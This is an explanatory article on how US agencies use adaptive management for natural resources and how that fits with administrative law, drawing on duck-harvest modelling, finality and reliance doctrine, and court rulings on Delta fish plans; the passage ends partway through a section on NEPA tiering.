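# Adaptive management in US administrative law: flexibility versus legal certainty

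## How adaptive management works and how US agencies make final decisions

Adaptive management is a method for managing natural resources, such as a river, a forest or a fish stock, when managers cannot be sure how the resource will respond to their actions. They set goals, act on their best current understanding, monitor the results, adjust their actions accordingly and repeat the cycle. Ecologists developed the method in the 1970s, and US agencies that manage land, water and wildlife have since widely adopted it, at least in name.

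Those agencies work under administrative law, which governs how government agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Usually, an agency studies a proposal, hears the public's objections, adopts a final decision and then defends it in court with the evidence it had gathered by the time it decided. An agency that plans to change course as results come in needs the freedom to revise its decisions. But more freedom to revise makes it harder for a rancher with a grazing permit, or a conservation group worried about a trout stream, to rely on what the agency has decided and hold it to that decision.

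### The idea and its eight steps

The ecologist C.S. Holling and his colleagues set out the method in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman 2010) traces it to dissatisfaction with environmental impact analysis, the practice of forecasting a project's effects before it starts. Ecosystems keep changing, so even a thorough forecast becomes outdated if it is made only once. Holling's group wanted managers to focus on collecting information, setting measures of success and monitoring outcomes, and to be willing to change. Carl Walters developed the idea further in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). In a passage quoted in *Integrating Adaptive Management and Oil and Gas Development* (Benson 2009), he denied that research and day-to-day regulation can be conveniently separated. He also doubted that the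 learning would ever finish, writing that it "probably never converges to a state of blissful equilibrium".

Descriptions of the cycle differ in how many steps they count. The version that Ruhl and Fischman use comes from a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, on which Ruhl himself sat. The committee reported in 2004 on the Klamath River basin, which straddles southern Oregon and northern California and where farming, fishing, tribal and wildlife interests had long fought over water. Its eight steps were:

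1. Define the problem.
2. Set goals and objectives for managing the ecosystem.
3. Establish the baseline, meaning the ecosystem's condition at the start.
4. Develop conceptual models of how the ecosystem works.
5. Select restoration actions.
6. Carry them out.
7. Monitor the ecosystem's response.
8. Evaluate the results and propose remedies.

In the evaluation step, managers regularly compare the ecosystem's present state with the baseline to measure progress, test their hypotheses, and adjust their experiments or design new ones. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, write the last step as evaluation followed by a return to step 1. Models are important to this process because a manager who monitors without one may learn that fish numbers fell, but not which belief about the river was mistaken. The committee found little of this in the Klamath basin,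 where agencies had mostly put off acting or had proceeded by trial and error in a crisis.

### The Interior Department's order and guide

The largest official effort to turn the theory into instructions came from the Department of the Interior, whose bureaus include the National Park Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Land Management. In March 2007 Secretary Dirk Kempthorne issued Secretary's Order 3270, which, as Benson reports, directed all the department's bureaus to use adaptive management whenever possible. "Possible" had a fairly demanding meaning. The order gave six conditions under which managers should consider the method:

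- The decision has real consequences.
- There is an opportunity to apply what managers learn.
- The objectives of management are clear.
- Reducing the uncertainty has high value.
- Managers can express the uncertainty as a set of competing, testable models.
- They can put in place an experimental design and a monitoring system with a reasonable expectation of reducing the uncertainty.

A technical guide, first published in 2007 and updated in 2009, accompanied the policy. *Adaptive Management* (Williams, Szaro and Shapiro 2009) uses the National Research Council's definition of adaptive management as flexible decision making that managers can adjust in the face of uncertainty as they learn the outcomes of their actions and other events. Under this definition, careful monitoring serves both science and policy, natural variability helps keep ecosystems resilient and productive, and the method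 is not trial and error. Learning is not an end in itself, and the method should be judged by how well it helps meet environmental, social and economic goals, adds to scientific knowledge and reduces tensions among the people involved.

Williams and colleagues divide adaptive management into a set-up phase of five steps and a repeated phase of four. Managers begin the set-up by engaging stakeholders, the people and organizations with an interest in the resource, and securing their commitment for the life of the project. Stakeholders may disagree about how the resource will behave, but they have to agree on the scope of the problem, the objectives and the possible actions. The objectives must be measurable, such as a 25 percent increase in the diversity of amphibians in a local watershed, because a goal like "improve water quality" is too vague to guide a choice. Managers then list possible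 actions that are different enough for their effects to be detected in the field, and build models that express rival hypotheses about how the resource responds. If two models predict the same response to management, it hardly matters which is right. Finally, managers design a monitoring plan that lets them distinguish between the models and check whether they are meeting their objectives.

In the repeated phase, managers choose an action based on the objectives, the resource's current condition and their present understanding. They monitor the response, compare it with each model's prediction, and choose again. Occasionally they also return to the set-up to reconsider the objectives or the models. Williams and colleagues warn that managers should do this less often than they repeat the ordinary cycle, because they cannot learn how to meet objectives that change faster than their knowledge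 grows.

#### Setting the duck season

Waterfowl hunting is the guide's clearest example. In 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service began using "adaptive harvest management" to set each year's hunting regulations. The objective is the largest long-term harvest consistent with the population goals in the North American Waterfowl Management Plan. The uncertainty is how hunting affects the population.

The guide's model follows mallards through a year. Suppose *N* birds are present in spring, a share *s* of them survives the summer, and in the fall there are *r* young birds for each adult. Hunters take a share *a* of the adults and *y* of the young, and a share *w* of the remaining birds survives the winter. The next spring's population is then

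*N* × *s* × [(1 − *a*) + *r*(1 − *y*)] × *w*.

Biologists disagreed about two of these quantities. Hunters may mostly take birds that would have died over the winter anyway, in which case *w* rises to offset the harvest, or hunting deaths may add to natural ones. Crowding in spring may depress reproduction, *r*, strongly or only weakly. Two views on each question give four models, each with its own forecast of how a short or long season will affect the population.

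After the season, managers compare the forecasts with the monitoring data and put more confidence in the models that predicted well. The guide leaves the method of updating open, but a common one is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the confidence in each model by the probability of the observed result under that model, then rescales the figures to add up to 100 percent. If all four models start at 25 percent and the observed count is twice as probable under one of them as under each of the others, that model rises to 40 percent and the others fall to 20 percent each. Managers then use the new weights in setting the next season's regulations.

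The program had unusual advantages. Williams and colleagues note that it started with involved stakeholders, well-developed models, an established decision process and long-running surveys. Its yearly cycle also suits adaptive management, because managers can assess one year's response before they set the next year's rules. In forestry, the relevant response may take decades to appear.

#### When the method fits

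Not every problem offers a yearly second chance, and Williams and colleagues are firm that many decisions should not be adaptive. They begin with two general conditions: a mandate to act despite uncertainty, and an institution with the capacity and commitment to sustain the work. To these they add six specific conditions that nearly match those in Order 3270, though the order also mentions an experimental design. A checklist at the front of the guide turns all this into nine questions, and a single "no" points the manager to some other approach. The questions cover:

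- whether there is a decision to make;
- whether managers can engage stakeholders;
- whether they can state their objectives explicitly;
- whether uncertainty about the effects of management is getting in the way;
- whether models can represent those effects;
- whether monitoring can inform the decision;
- whether managers can measure progress;
- whether they can adjust their actions afterwards;
- whether the whole process fits the applicable law.

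Removing a large dam fails the test because the decision is made only once, although what managers learn may help with the next dam. A small refuge may also fail it if activity on the surrounding private land outweighs anything the refuge manager does. Endangered species are a harder case. Experimenting may be too dangerous when a bad result could mean extinction, but Williams and colleagues point out that doing nothing also carries a risk, and they suggest thresholds to prevent the worst outcomes.

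The value of information, the fourth condition in the order, is probably the least familiar. It is high when better knowledge would change managers' decisions. If they would do the same thing whichever model turned out to be correct, years of monitoring would be of very little use to them.

#### Active and passive versions

Adaptive management can be passive or active. In passive adaptive management, managers apply what looks like the best option and learn from whatever the monitoring happens to show. In active adaptive management, they choose actions partly for what those actions will reveal, and may run several side by side as an experiment. The Five Rivers project, begun in 1998 on 32,000 acres of national forest in coastal Oregon, compared three treatments: leaving tree plantations to grow old with no intervention except road closures, thinning them lightly and often while maintaining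 the roads, and thinning them heavily before closing the roads for 30 years.

Managers usually learn faster from active adaptive management, but they give up some immediate results. Both versions differ from simply tracking a resource and reacting to its condition, which managers sometimes mistake for adaptive management. Williams and colleagues concede that agencies seldom practice the method as the guide describes it, even though many planning documents call for it. Ruhl and Fischman use the term "a/m-lite" for the diluted form that agencies tend to adopt instead.

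#### Whether the policy is still in force

The U.S. Department of the Interior treats Secretary's Orders as temporary, which means they either expire or become chapters of its Departmental Manual. Order 3270 seems, in substance, to have become a chapter. Eleven months after the order, the department's *Adaptive Management Implementation Policy* (2008) added adaptive management to the manual. The department's *Adaptive Management Implementation Policy* (2023) replaced that chapter and kept the guide as the technical basis for the department's practice. The 2023 policy has no expiry date, and no repeal had come to light by early December 2026. However, the Bureau of Land Management's *Adaptive Management Science and Policy*, a memorandum that implemented manual chapters on climate science and adaptation, is now inactive because it was rescinded under an executive order on "harmful" earlier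 actions.

At most, the policy binds the department's own staff. The 2023 chapter expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a citizen who thinks a bureau has ignored its monitoring data would have to sue under another law.

### How an agency reaches a final decision

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) is the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. To adopt a rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and then issues the final version, a process called notice and comment. Many decisions that call for adaptive management, such as permits and operating plans for dams, are not rules, and public debate about them tends to come through environmental statutes instead.

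A person who objects to the result can generally sue under the APA once there is final agency action, a decision that ends the agency's deliberation and has legal consequences. A draft or tentative view does not qualify. The court usually applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, checking whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation supported by its record, the material on which officials relied. Judges insist on the reasons the agency had at the time and do not substitute the policy they would have preferred. Ruhl and Fischman cite *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept justifications offered after the decision in place of a record made while the agency was deciding.

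The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) also requires an agency to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS) before taking a major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. An EIS is a detailed study of the action's expected effects and of the alternatives. The agency typically publishes a draft, then a final statement, then a record of its decision. A shorter environmental assessment may be enough for lesser actions, and some categories of action need neither document. NEPA governs only procedure, so it does not stop an agency from approving a harmful project that it has honestly studied.

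The regulations that implement these duties have changed since Williams and colleagues wrote their guide. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the removal of the government-wide regulations, including the one quoted in the guide on when an agency must supplement an EIS. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed a similar cut to the department's own rules. On its web page *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, the department says it rescinded about 80 percent of its earlier rules and moved most of those into a handbook. The statutory duty to prepare an EIS remains, but the guide's legal chapter is no longer reliable on the details.

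The Endangered Species Act (ESA) is stricter, because it sets a substantive standard, a result the agency must achieve. A federal agency may not carry out, fund or authorize an action likely to jeopardize the continued existence of a listed species. If its action may affect such a species, the agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species and for fish that migrate between sea and river, such as salmon, the National Marine Fisheries Service. In a formal consultation, the wildlife agency gives its finding in a biological opinion. As Ruhl and Fischman read the consultation regulations, the Fish and Wildlife Service has to settle the jeopardy question in a single judgment at the outset, including any harm that would appear only years later. It can reopen the question only if the federal government still controls the action and new information, or a change in the action,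 reveals effects the Service had not considered.

### The switch and the dial

Ruhl and Fischman compare the conventional agency decision to flipping a toggle switch. While the agency deliberates, everything is still open, and groups read the drafts, argue over the alternatives and put their objections on the record. Once the agency acts, it carries out and defends a fixed plan. Adaptive management is more like turning a dial a little at a time as information arrives.

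The switch protects transparency and certainty. People know when to comment and on what, and afterwards they know what the agency has committed to. A judge has one decision and one record to review. But this produces good policy only if the agency can predict the consequences of its choice reasonably well before making it. Ruhl and Fischman doubt that agencies can do so for complex ecosystems, and they think climate change will make the forecasts worse. Craig and Ruhl add that an agency expecting to face commenters and then judges has a strong incentive to put every conceivable analysis into a single decision and never reopen it.

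Adaptive management leaves room for learning because the agency can act before it knows everything and correct itself later. Ruhl and Fischman say that adaptive management theory therefore values better models and outcomes above fair process. That seems a little harsh on the Interior guide, which puts stakeholders first and calls for possible actions to be spelled out in advance. Their concern about judicial review is harder to answer. They argue that courts are better equipped to review a one-time decision than ongoing adjustments, and that Congress has given judges few standards for telling a justified adjustment from an arbitrary one.

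Duck hunting regulation suggests that adaptive management and final decisions can sometimes work together. The Fish and Wildlife Service issues new hunting regulations every year, so each adjustment is also a new final decision, with its own comment opportunity and record. A permit or dam operating plan that runs for decades has no such yearly decision.

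## Public comment, finality and reliance: what stands in the way of revising a decision

Suppose a national park's regulations allow 100 motorboats a day on a lake where loons nest. After three summers of counting chicks, the park's biologists conclude that boats are driving the birds off their nests, and they recommend a limit of 80. Adaptive managers monitor conditions so that they can make this kind of change. The park's lawyers will want to know whether the park has to take public comment again, whether anyone can sue, and what the park owes the tour company that bought two new boats because the limit was 100.

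### From 100 boats to 80

Because the limit is in a regulation, the park generally has to amend it by the same procedure used to adopt it, a principle the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The park must therefore put the limit of 80 through notice and comment. An agency can skip that procedure for "good cause", such as an emergency, but a problem the park has watched for three summers is hard to present as an emergency.

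The park could have avoided the second round of comment if its original rule had set the limit at 100 boats and lowered it to 80 in any summer after the chick count drops below 12. This kind of clause is a trigger, a measurable threshold fixed in advance that obliges the agency to take a stated step. Anyone who objects to 80 boats can say so when the park proposes the rule, and when the count later falls, the park is only applying it. A looser clause that lets the superintendent "adjust the limit as conditions require" is much more vulnerable to challenge. Nobody could have commented usefully on a limit of 80, or of 20, and an opponent can argue that the new number is a new rule. An agency therefore gets the most freedom later by being precise at the start, but it can be precise only about changes it has anticipated.

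If the park had put the limit in individual permits, the notice-and-comment procedure for rules would not apply. The permit's terms and the statute authorizing it would largely determine what the park could change. The APA also gives the permit holder some protection, because an agency must normally give written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or revoking a license.

Whether the tour company can sue depends on whether the agency's action is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a final action must end the agency's deliberation and must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. In that case, ranchers and irrigation districts in the Klamath basin challenged a biological opinion that called for minimum reservoir levels to protect two species of sucker. The Supreme Court held that the opinion was final because it changed the legal terms on which the Bureau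 of Reclamation could run its irrigation project. The biologists' recommendation of 80 boats would fail the test, but the limit would pass once the park adopted it, since an operator who sent out an 81st boat would risk a penalty.

An agency's binding decision can be final, and so open to challenge in court, even if the agency calls it provisional. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered an Idaho couple to restore a building lot that it considered a protected wetland, and had invited them to discuss the order informally. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the possibility of reconsideration did not make the order any less final. It reasoned similarly in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), about wetland determinations that the Corps could revise on new information. Adaptive managers may find these rulings inconvenient, since every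 binding adjustment can bring its own lawsuit. But under the opposite rule, an agency could govern for years through "provisional" orders that no judge ever reviewed.

### Ruhl's case that the law rewards deciding once

Ruhl (2005), in *Regulation by Adaptive Management*, argued that these steps lead agencies to decide once and leave the decision alone. He borrowed a distinction from the legal scholars Sidney Shapiro and Robert Glicksman between front-end decisions, in which analysis and public debate end before adoption, and back-end decisions, which agencies can adjust once results come in. Adaptive management depends on back-end adjustment, but administrative law imposes nearly all its requirements before adoption. Ruhl reasoned that if each turn of the adaptive cycle triggers the full procedure, the cycle will turn "slowly and painfully".

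Ruhl's figures come from a study of 392 federal rules issued in November and December 2003. Agencies took an average of 322 days from proposal to final rule, but 414 days for rules that drew comments and 472 for rules they changed significantly. Ruhl concluded that a single adaptation can add about 150 days. That is probably too high, because complicated rules attract both comments and changes; compared with all rules that drew comments, the gap is 58 days. The study measured changes made before adoption, so it bears only indirectly on how long it takes to reopen a rule years later. Still, a manager who wants to adjust a limit between one summer and the next cannot wait even 322 days.

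Ruhl's stronger argument concerns NEPA. He reads two 2004 Supreme Court decisions, *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* and *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen*, as holding that NEPA does not apply where an agency has no discretion left over an action. An agency that keeps no discretion after its decision therefore avoids further environmental review, while one that keeps the power to adjust can still be subject to it. Ruhl's example is the Army Corps of Engineers' management of the Missouri River. The state of Missouri claimed that an adaptive approach would let the Corps escape NEPA whenever it altered the river's flow. A federal district court rejected the claim in 2004, partly because the Corps accepted that a major change of policy would require compliance with NEPA. Ruhl doubted that this was much of a victory for the Corps, since opponents could now litigate over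 whether each adjustment was major.

Agencies face obstacles besides procedure. Ruhl also cites a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, on why innovative state programs struggled to win EPA approval. The report listed as causes a lack of explicit legal authority and "cultural resistance" among EPA staff. Changing the comment rules would not remove that resistance.

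### What an agency owes people who relied on the old rule

The tour company's two boats give it a reliance interest, the stake someone has in a rule after arranging their affairs in the expectation that it would not change. Four Supreme Court decisions set out how far that interest protects the company.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) arose after the Federal Communications Commission began to penalize isolated swearing on television, which it had previously tolerated. The Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is doing so, stay within its statute and give good reasons. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. An adaptive agency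 will often contradict its earlier findings as it learns from monitoring, and it can use the monitoring results to provide that explanation.

In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a 2011 Department of Labor regulation because the department had barely explained its change of position. For more than thirty years, the department had treated service advisers at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay, and dealers had set wages accordingly.

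*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) may be the most instructive of the four for adaptive management. The department had ended a program that shielded from deportation some people brought to the country as children. The government argued that nobody could rely on the program, because it granted protection for only two years at a time and expressly conferred no rights. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that such disclaimers affect how strong the reliance is, but that the department itself had to weigh that reliance before acting and had not. By the same reasoning, if a park labels its boat limit "subject to adaptive management", a tour company has a weaker claim to have relied on the limit, but the park must still consider that claim before it decides on a change.

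Under *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a court must first decide whether the agency changed its position at all. Makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids argued that the Food and Drug Administration had rejected their applications for lacking kinds of evidence that its guidance had not required. The Court found that the guidance had never committed the agency to accepting less, so most of the claim failed. It sent back the narrower question of whether the agency's failure to review the companies' marketing plans had made any difference. An agency that announces from the start that limits will follow the loon count can therefore argue that a move to 80 boats carries out its policy rather than changing it.

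None of these rulings forbids a revision. The tour company is entitled to have the park consider its boats and explain the decision, but it may still lose the money. Landowners negotiating over endangered species wanted a firmer assurance than this.

### "No Surprises" and who pays for new knowledge

The ESA prohibits killing or injuring endangered animals, and the Fish and Wildlife Service has read this to include destroying habitat where the destruction kills or injures them. In 1982 Congress allowed landowners to get permits for harm incidental to a lawful project if they submit a habitat conservation plan (HCP) that minimizes and offsets the harm as far as practicable. Few applied at first. By Ruhl's account, the Service had issued only 12 permits by 1992 but 225 by October 1997, after Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt turned the program into something closer to contract negotiation.

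Babbitt's offer included a policy called "No Surprises", which he announced in 1994 and which became a regulation in 1998. It distinguishes "changed circumstances" from "unforeseen circumstances". Changed circumstances are events that the people writing the plan could reasonably anticipate, such as fire or drought. The landowner must carry out any response the plan specifies for them, but the Service cannot demand any other response without the landowner's consent. In unforeseen circumstances, the Service may ask for adjustments within the habitat and conservation program already agreed, but it cannot require more land, water or money, or new restrictions on other land. The Service must also prove that the circumstances were unforeseen. The policy protects only landowners who are properly carrying out their plans.

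Suppose a developer sets aside 500 acres for a rare butterfly and promises to restore another 50 if drought pushes the count below a stated number. In year 12 this happens, and the developer pays for the 50 acres. In year 15 new research that nobody had anticipated shows that the butterfly needs 700 acres. The developer owes nothing toward the missing 150. The Service can ask for different management of the existing 550 acres or find public money to buy the rest, but if it does neither, the butterfly goes without the habitat it needs. The arrangement gives landowners a reason to keep the list of anticipated events short. In 2000 the wildlife agencies tried to counter this with a policy that called for adaptive provisions in plans with significant data gaps and required the range of possible adjustments to be settled before the permit was issued.

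In 1999 the Service also adopted a rule allowing it to revoke permits as a last resort. It had not first invited comment on the rule, and a federal district court struck it down for that reason in 2003 in *Spirit of the Sage Council v. Norton*. The Service took comments and readopted the rule in 2004, and the court upheld both rules in 2007.

Permit holders have had similar worries about wetlands. A developer who fills a wetland may have to restore or create another, and a 2008 rule from the Army Corps and the EPA required plans for this work to include adaptive management and at least five years of monitoring. Commenters feared that the Corps could use adaptive management to keep adding conditions indefinitely. The agencies tied the developer's duties to performance standards, which gave those duties a defined end, although the Corps could revise the standards if the project ran into difficulty.

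Environmental groups tend to fear that an agency and a landowner will quietly agree to do less. Holly Doremus, in *Preserving Citizen Participation in the Era of Reinvention* (1999), criticized negotiated habitat conservation plans for sidelining citizens. The Endangered Species Act guarantees a 30-day comment period on a permit application, but by then the landowner and the Service may have spent years working out the terms. If they later renegotiate under an adaptive clause, outsiders may not get a comment period at all.

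Ruhl took nearly the opposite view of the program's troubles. He blamed its loss of flexibility on lawsuits by environmental groups and on judges he thought were too ready to side with them. He disclosed that he had represented applicants for these permits in private practice. His complaint is compatible with Doremus's, though, because citizens shut out of the bargaining can do little except sue.

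### Reweighting the mallard models

The Fish and Wildlife Service's duck program escaped most of these difficulties for three decades. Johnson, in *Adaptive Harvest Management 2001 Duck Hunting Season*, lists the weight that each of its four models of mallards in the middle of the continent carried from year to year:

| Hunting deaths | Effect of crowding | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
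| Add to natural deaths | Strong | 25% | 65.479% | 53.015% | 97.466% |
| Add to natural deaths | Weak | 25% | 34.514% | 46.872% | 2.532% |
| Offset by fewer natural deaths | Strong | 25% | 0.006% | 0.112% | 0.001% |
| Offset by fewer natural deaths | Weak | 25% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

To calculate each new column of weights, the biologists ran each model 10,000 times, varying the starting population, the number of ponds and the harvest rate within their margins of error. They used the spread of predicted counts to work out how probable the actual count was under each model. The 1996 count of 8.887 million birds was about 1.9 times as probable under the leading model as under its nearest rival, the weak-crowding model, and more than ten thousand times as probable as under either of the others. Because the models had started with equal weights, the new weights were proportional to these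 probabilities. The 1997 count of 10.966 million was about 1.7 times as probable under the weak-crowding model as under the leading one. Multiplying the old weights by those odds (65.5 × 1 against 34.5 × 1.7) and rescaling gives roughly 53 to 47. The biologists never let a weight fall below 0.001 percent, so that a discredited model could recover.

The floor was a sensible precaution. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2022 Hunting Season* (2021) gives the weights as of 2019, the last update before the pandemic stopped the surveys. By then the weak-crowding models held more than 99 percent of the weight, and the models with offsetting deaths had climbed back to 28 percent. The report also shows the weak-crowding models ahead for most of the period since 1995, so the reversal must partly reflect revised models as well as new counts. Johnson had warned in 2001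 that weights can move unrealistically fast when the calculation leaves out some sources of uncertainty. If the Service had written the model that appeared best in 2001 into a permanent rule, it would later have had to undo that rule.

The Service now uses a single model of mid-continent mallards instead of reweighting these four, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2025 Hunting Season* (2024). Each year it re-estimates how strongly hunting affects survival and crowding affects reproduction. The 2024 count was 6.61 million, and the calculation called for the "liberal" package, the most generous of four fixed options. The others are "moderate", "restrictive" and a closed season. Delta Waterfowl's *Eastern Survey Area Duck Populations Remain Strong* reports that in the Atlantic states the liberal package allows 60 days of hunting and six ducks a day,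 and that it applies again in 2026–27.

The objective changed as well. For the 2022 season, the calculation gave harvest less value when the Service expected the population to fall short of 8.5 million. The 2025 report describes the objective as simply maximizing long-term harvest. Population counts cannot show which objective is right, so public comment arguably matters most in choosing between them.

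Several features suited the program to yearly rulemaking:

- The regulations expired after each season, so nobody could claim a promise about the next one.
- The Service worked out in advance which package would follow from each combination of birds and ponds, and commenters could check the choice against the data.
- The program is passive adaptive management, so the Service never had to defend a season chosen as an experiment.
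- A single environmental impact statement, last supplemented in 2013, covered the whole series of decisions.

It probably also helped that the answer was so often "liberal", which gave hunters little to sue about.

Even so, the procedure was burdensome, as each season took at least four *Federal Register* documents, and from 2018 to 2025 the final rule appeared on average seven days before hunting began. The Service ended yearly rulemaking at the end of August 2026. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) sets out the process and the duck packages in permanent regulations. The Service still sets harvest levels every year, but it announces season lengths and bag limits in a memorandum issued every three years, or sooner if the established decision rules require a change. Nearly all the 28 commenters, including the state-run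 councils that help set the seasons, objected to the three-year cycle. The Service kept it, replying that it would update the memorandum in any year if the data showed that a change was needed.

This is the trigger from the boat example, applied nationally. The Service needs a new rulemaking to change the duck packages, to open a season on a species that had none in 2024–25, or to be more generous than its decision rules allow. In an urgent case, it can be stricter than those rules without a new rulemaking if it explains why in the memorandum. The public gets at least 30 days to comment, but only after the memorandum is released.

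Opponents can point out that the Migratory Bird Treaty Act directs the Secretary of the Interior to adopt regulations on hunting. A bag limit that binds every duck hunter in the country looks much like a regulation, whatever the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service calls the document that contains it. The Service answers that the act gives the Secretary broad discretion and does not require a new rulemaking every year.

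## How federal courts have judged adaptive management plans

If a hunter or a conservation group challenges the duck memorandum, a judge will decide whether the Service may adjust its limits this way. Federal judges have faced similar questions since the 1990s, mostly in disputes over forests, rivers and endangered species. They have generally approved of the idea of adaptive management but have often rejected agencies' specific plans.

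### The first 31 rulings

In May 2010 Ruhl and Fischman searched two legal databases for federal court decisions containing the phrase "adaptive management" and found 120. These included 69 challenges to adaptive management of natural resources. In most of them the phrase only described the background to another dispute. In 31 decisions the court ruled on whether the agency's use of adaptive management was lawful, and the government lost more than half.

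That is a poor record, given how much judges usually defer to agencies, but agencies that manage natural resources often lose. Ruhl and Fischman cite a study of 729 challenges to Forest Service decisions between 1989 and 2002, of which the agency won only 57.6 percent. Some of the losses among the 31 had little to do with adaptive management. For example, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, faulted a 2004 plan for the Sierra Nevada forests because the Forest Service had considered too few alternatives, while a district court upheld the plan's adaptive provisions. The search also missed disputes that never produced an opinion on adaptive management, and opinions that reviewed an adaptive measure without using the term. The rulings are good evidence of why courts fault plans, but probably not of how likely a particular plan is to survive a challenge.

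Most of the plans that reached court were a/m-lite, Ruhl and Fischman's name for a watered-down version of adaptive management. The agency promises to monitor and adjust, but almost never states a hypothesis to test and often doesn't specify what result would prompt a change or what the change would be. Ruhl and Fischman mainly blame tight budgets and political pressure. Field managers who are short of money do the management work and postpone the learning until funding improves. At worst, an agency promises later adjustment to put off a decision it would rather not make.

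The National Elk Refuge in Wyoming shows that an adaptive management plan can survive in court without stating its criteria. The refuge's managers feed elk through the winter, which crowds the animals together. In their 2007 plan, they promised to move away from feeding under a "structured framework" of criteria and to reduce the herd from 13,000 to 11,000, but they did not describe the framework or state the criteria. A district court upheld the plan in 2010 and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2011, since the judges had to decide only whether the managers had broken the law, not whether they would learn anything.

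Large plans did better in court than small ones. Four large plans produced about half of the rulings, and the agencies won most of the disputes over them. The four covered 24.4 million acres in Washington, Oregon and northwestern California, 11.5 million acres of forest in the Sierra Nevada, the Army Corps' dams on the Missouri River, and the water system of California's Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta. Ruhl and Fischman attribute the advantage to the room that large plans leave for adjustment. A manager with millions of acres can log one area, leave another alone for comparison, and make up in a third for the harm done in the first. Large plans also attract money for monitoring. The explanation is plausible, but four disputes are weak evidence for it, and the agencies had mixed results in the Delta, probably the most complex of the four.

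### Two plans for the Delta

The Delta, where the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet, lies east of San Francisco Bay. Federal and state pumps there send water south to farms and cities. The pumps kill delta smelt, a small fish that lives nowhere else, and dams upstream affect the temperature of the water where salmon spawn. The Fish and Wildlife Service wrote a biological opinion on the smelt, and the National Marine Fisheries Service wrote one on salmon and steelhead. Both agencies concluded that the water projects would not jeopardize the fish and relied on adaptive management to protect them. Environmental groups challenged both opinions before the same district judge, Oliver Wanger.

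The smelt plan listed six warning signs, such as a low count in the previous fall's survey or spawning females in the water. When a sign crossed its threshold, a working group from several agencies would decide whether to meet and whether to recommend one or more of four responses:

- reduce pumping;
- change the operation of barriers in the southern Delta;
- change the flow of the San Joaquin River;
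- change the operation of the gates on a cross channel.

A second group, made up of managers, could accept or reject the recommendation. In *NRDC v. Kempthorne* (2007), Wanger held that this was not enough, because the plan never required anyone to pump less water or move a gate. The Service had conceded that the projects would harm the smelt, and it was counting on the plan to avoid or minimize that harm. He ruled that the ESA requires protective measures to be specific, enforceable and reasonably certain to happen.

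California's Department of Water Resources, which runs the state pumps, replied that a fixed response might be the wrong one because biologists could not explain why smelt numbers swung so widely. The threshold for young smelt caught at the pumps was also zero in May and June, so an automatic rule would take effect whenever a single fish was caught. Wanger answered that an agency can commit to measurable goals and required actions and still adjust them. He pointed to a habitat conservation plan for the Natomas Basin, near Sacramento, which funded conservation through a fee on developers. Its managers could change the fee or the size of the reserves as they learned more, but they had to act.

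The department also offered evidence that managers had acted on the warning signs twice in 2005. Wanger refused to consider it because those events came after the Service had finished its opinion. Courts ordinarily limit the record this way, but the rule fits adaptive management badly, because the court had to judge a plan based on learning from experience without considering how it had worked in practice.

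The salmon plan fared better in *Pacific Coast Federation v. Gutierrez* (2008), where Wanger upheld the part of the biological opinion that governed water temperature. Salmon eggs start to die when the water reaches 57°F, and none survive at 62°F, so the opinion required the Bureau of Reclamation to keep the Sacramento River at or below a daily average of 56°F from mid-April through September. The more cold water Shasta Reservoir held on May 1, the farther downstream the Bureau had to meet this limit. If it expected to miss the limit even at the point farthest upstream, it had to reopen consultation with the fisheries agency before announcing how much water its customers would get. The Bureau was permitted to harm salmon only if it followed these terms, and violations carried civil and criminal penalties.

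The salmon plan was looser than the word "binding" suggests. It fixed the water temperature but let the two agencies move the point where that temperature had to be met. They had already moved it upstream in most of the previous ten years, and doing so made about 42 percent of the winter-run salmon's available spawning habitat less suitable. The salmon plan differed from the smelt plan in the consequence of missing the target. If the Bureau missed the required temperature, it had to go back to the fisheries agency before it could promise anyone water, whereas a bad smelt count led at most to a meeting and a recommendation.

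Wanger still sent the salmon opinion back on other grounds. One was that the fisheries agency had assumed the climate of 1922 to 1994 would continue for another 25 years and had ignored the available research on warming.

Ruhl and Fischman's most important finding from this pair of cases is that procedures for adapting a plan cannot replace a showing that it will meet the substantive standard. The smelt plan was far more detailed than most a/m-lite plans, but nearly all the detail was about who would meet and when.

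### New information and new plans in the Northwest forests

Under NEPA, an agency that changes course as it learns may have to write a new environmental impact statement (EIS) each time. Ruhl and Fischman found that agencies can often avoid this through tiering, which means writing one broad EIS for a whole region or program and then a shorter study for each project that refers back to it. If the broad EIS covers the likely adjustments, a later adjustment may require little new analysis.

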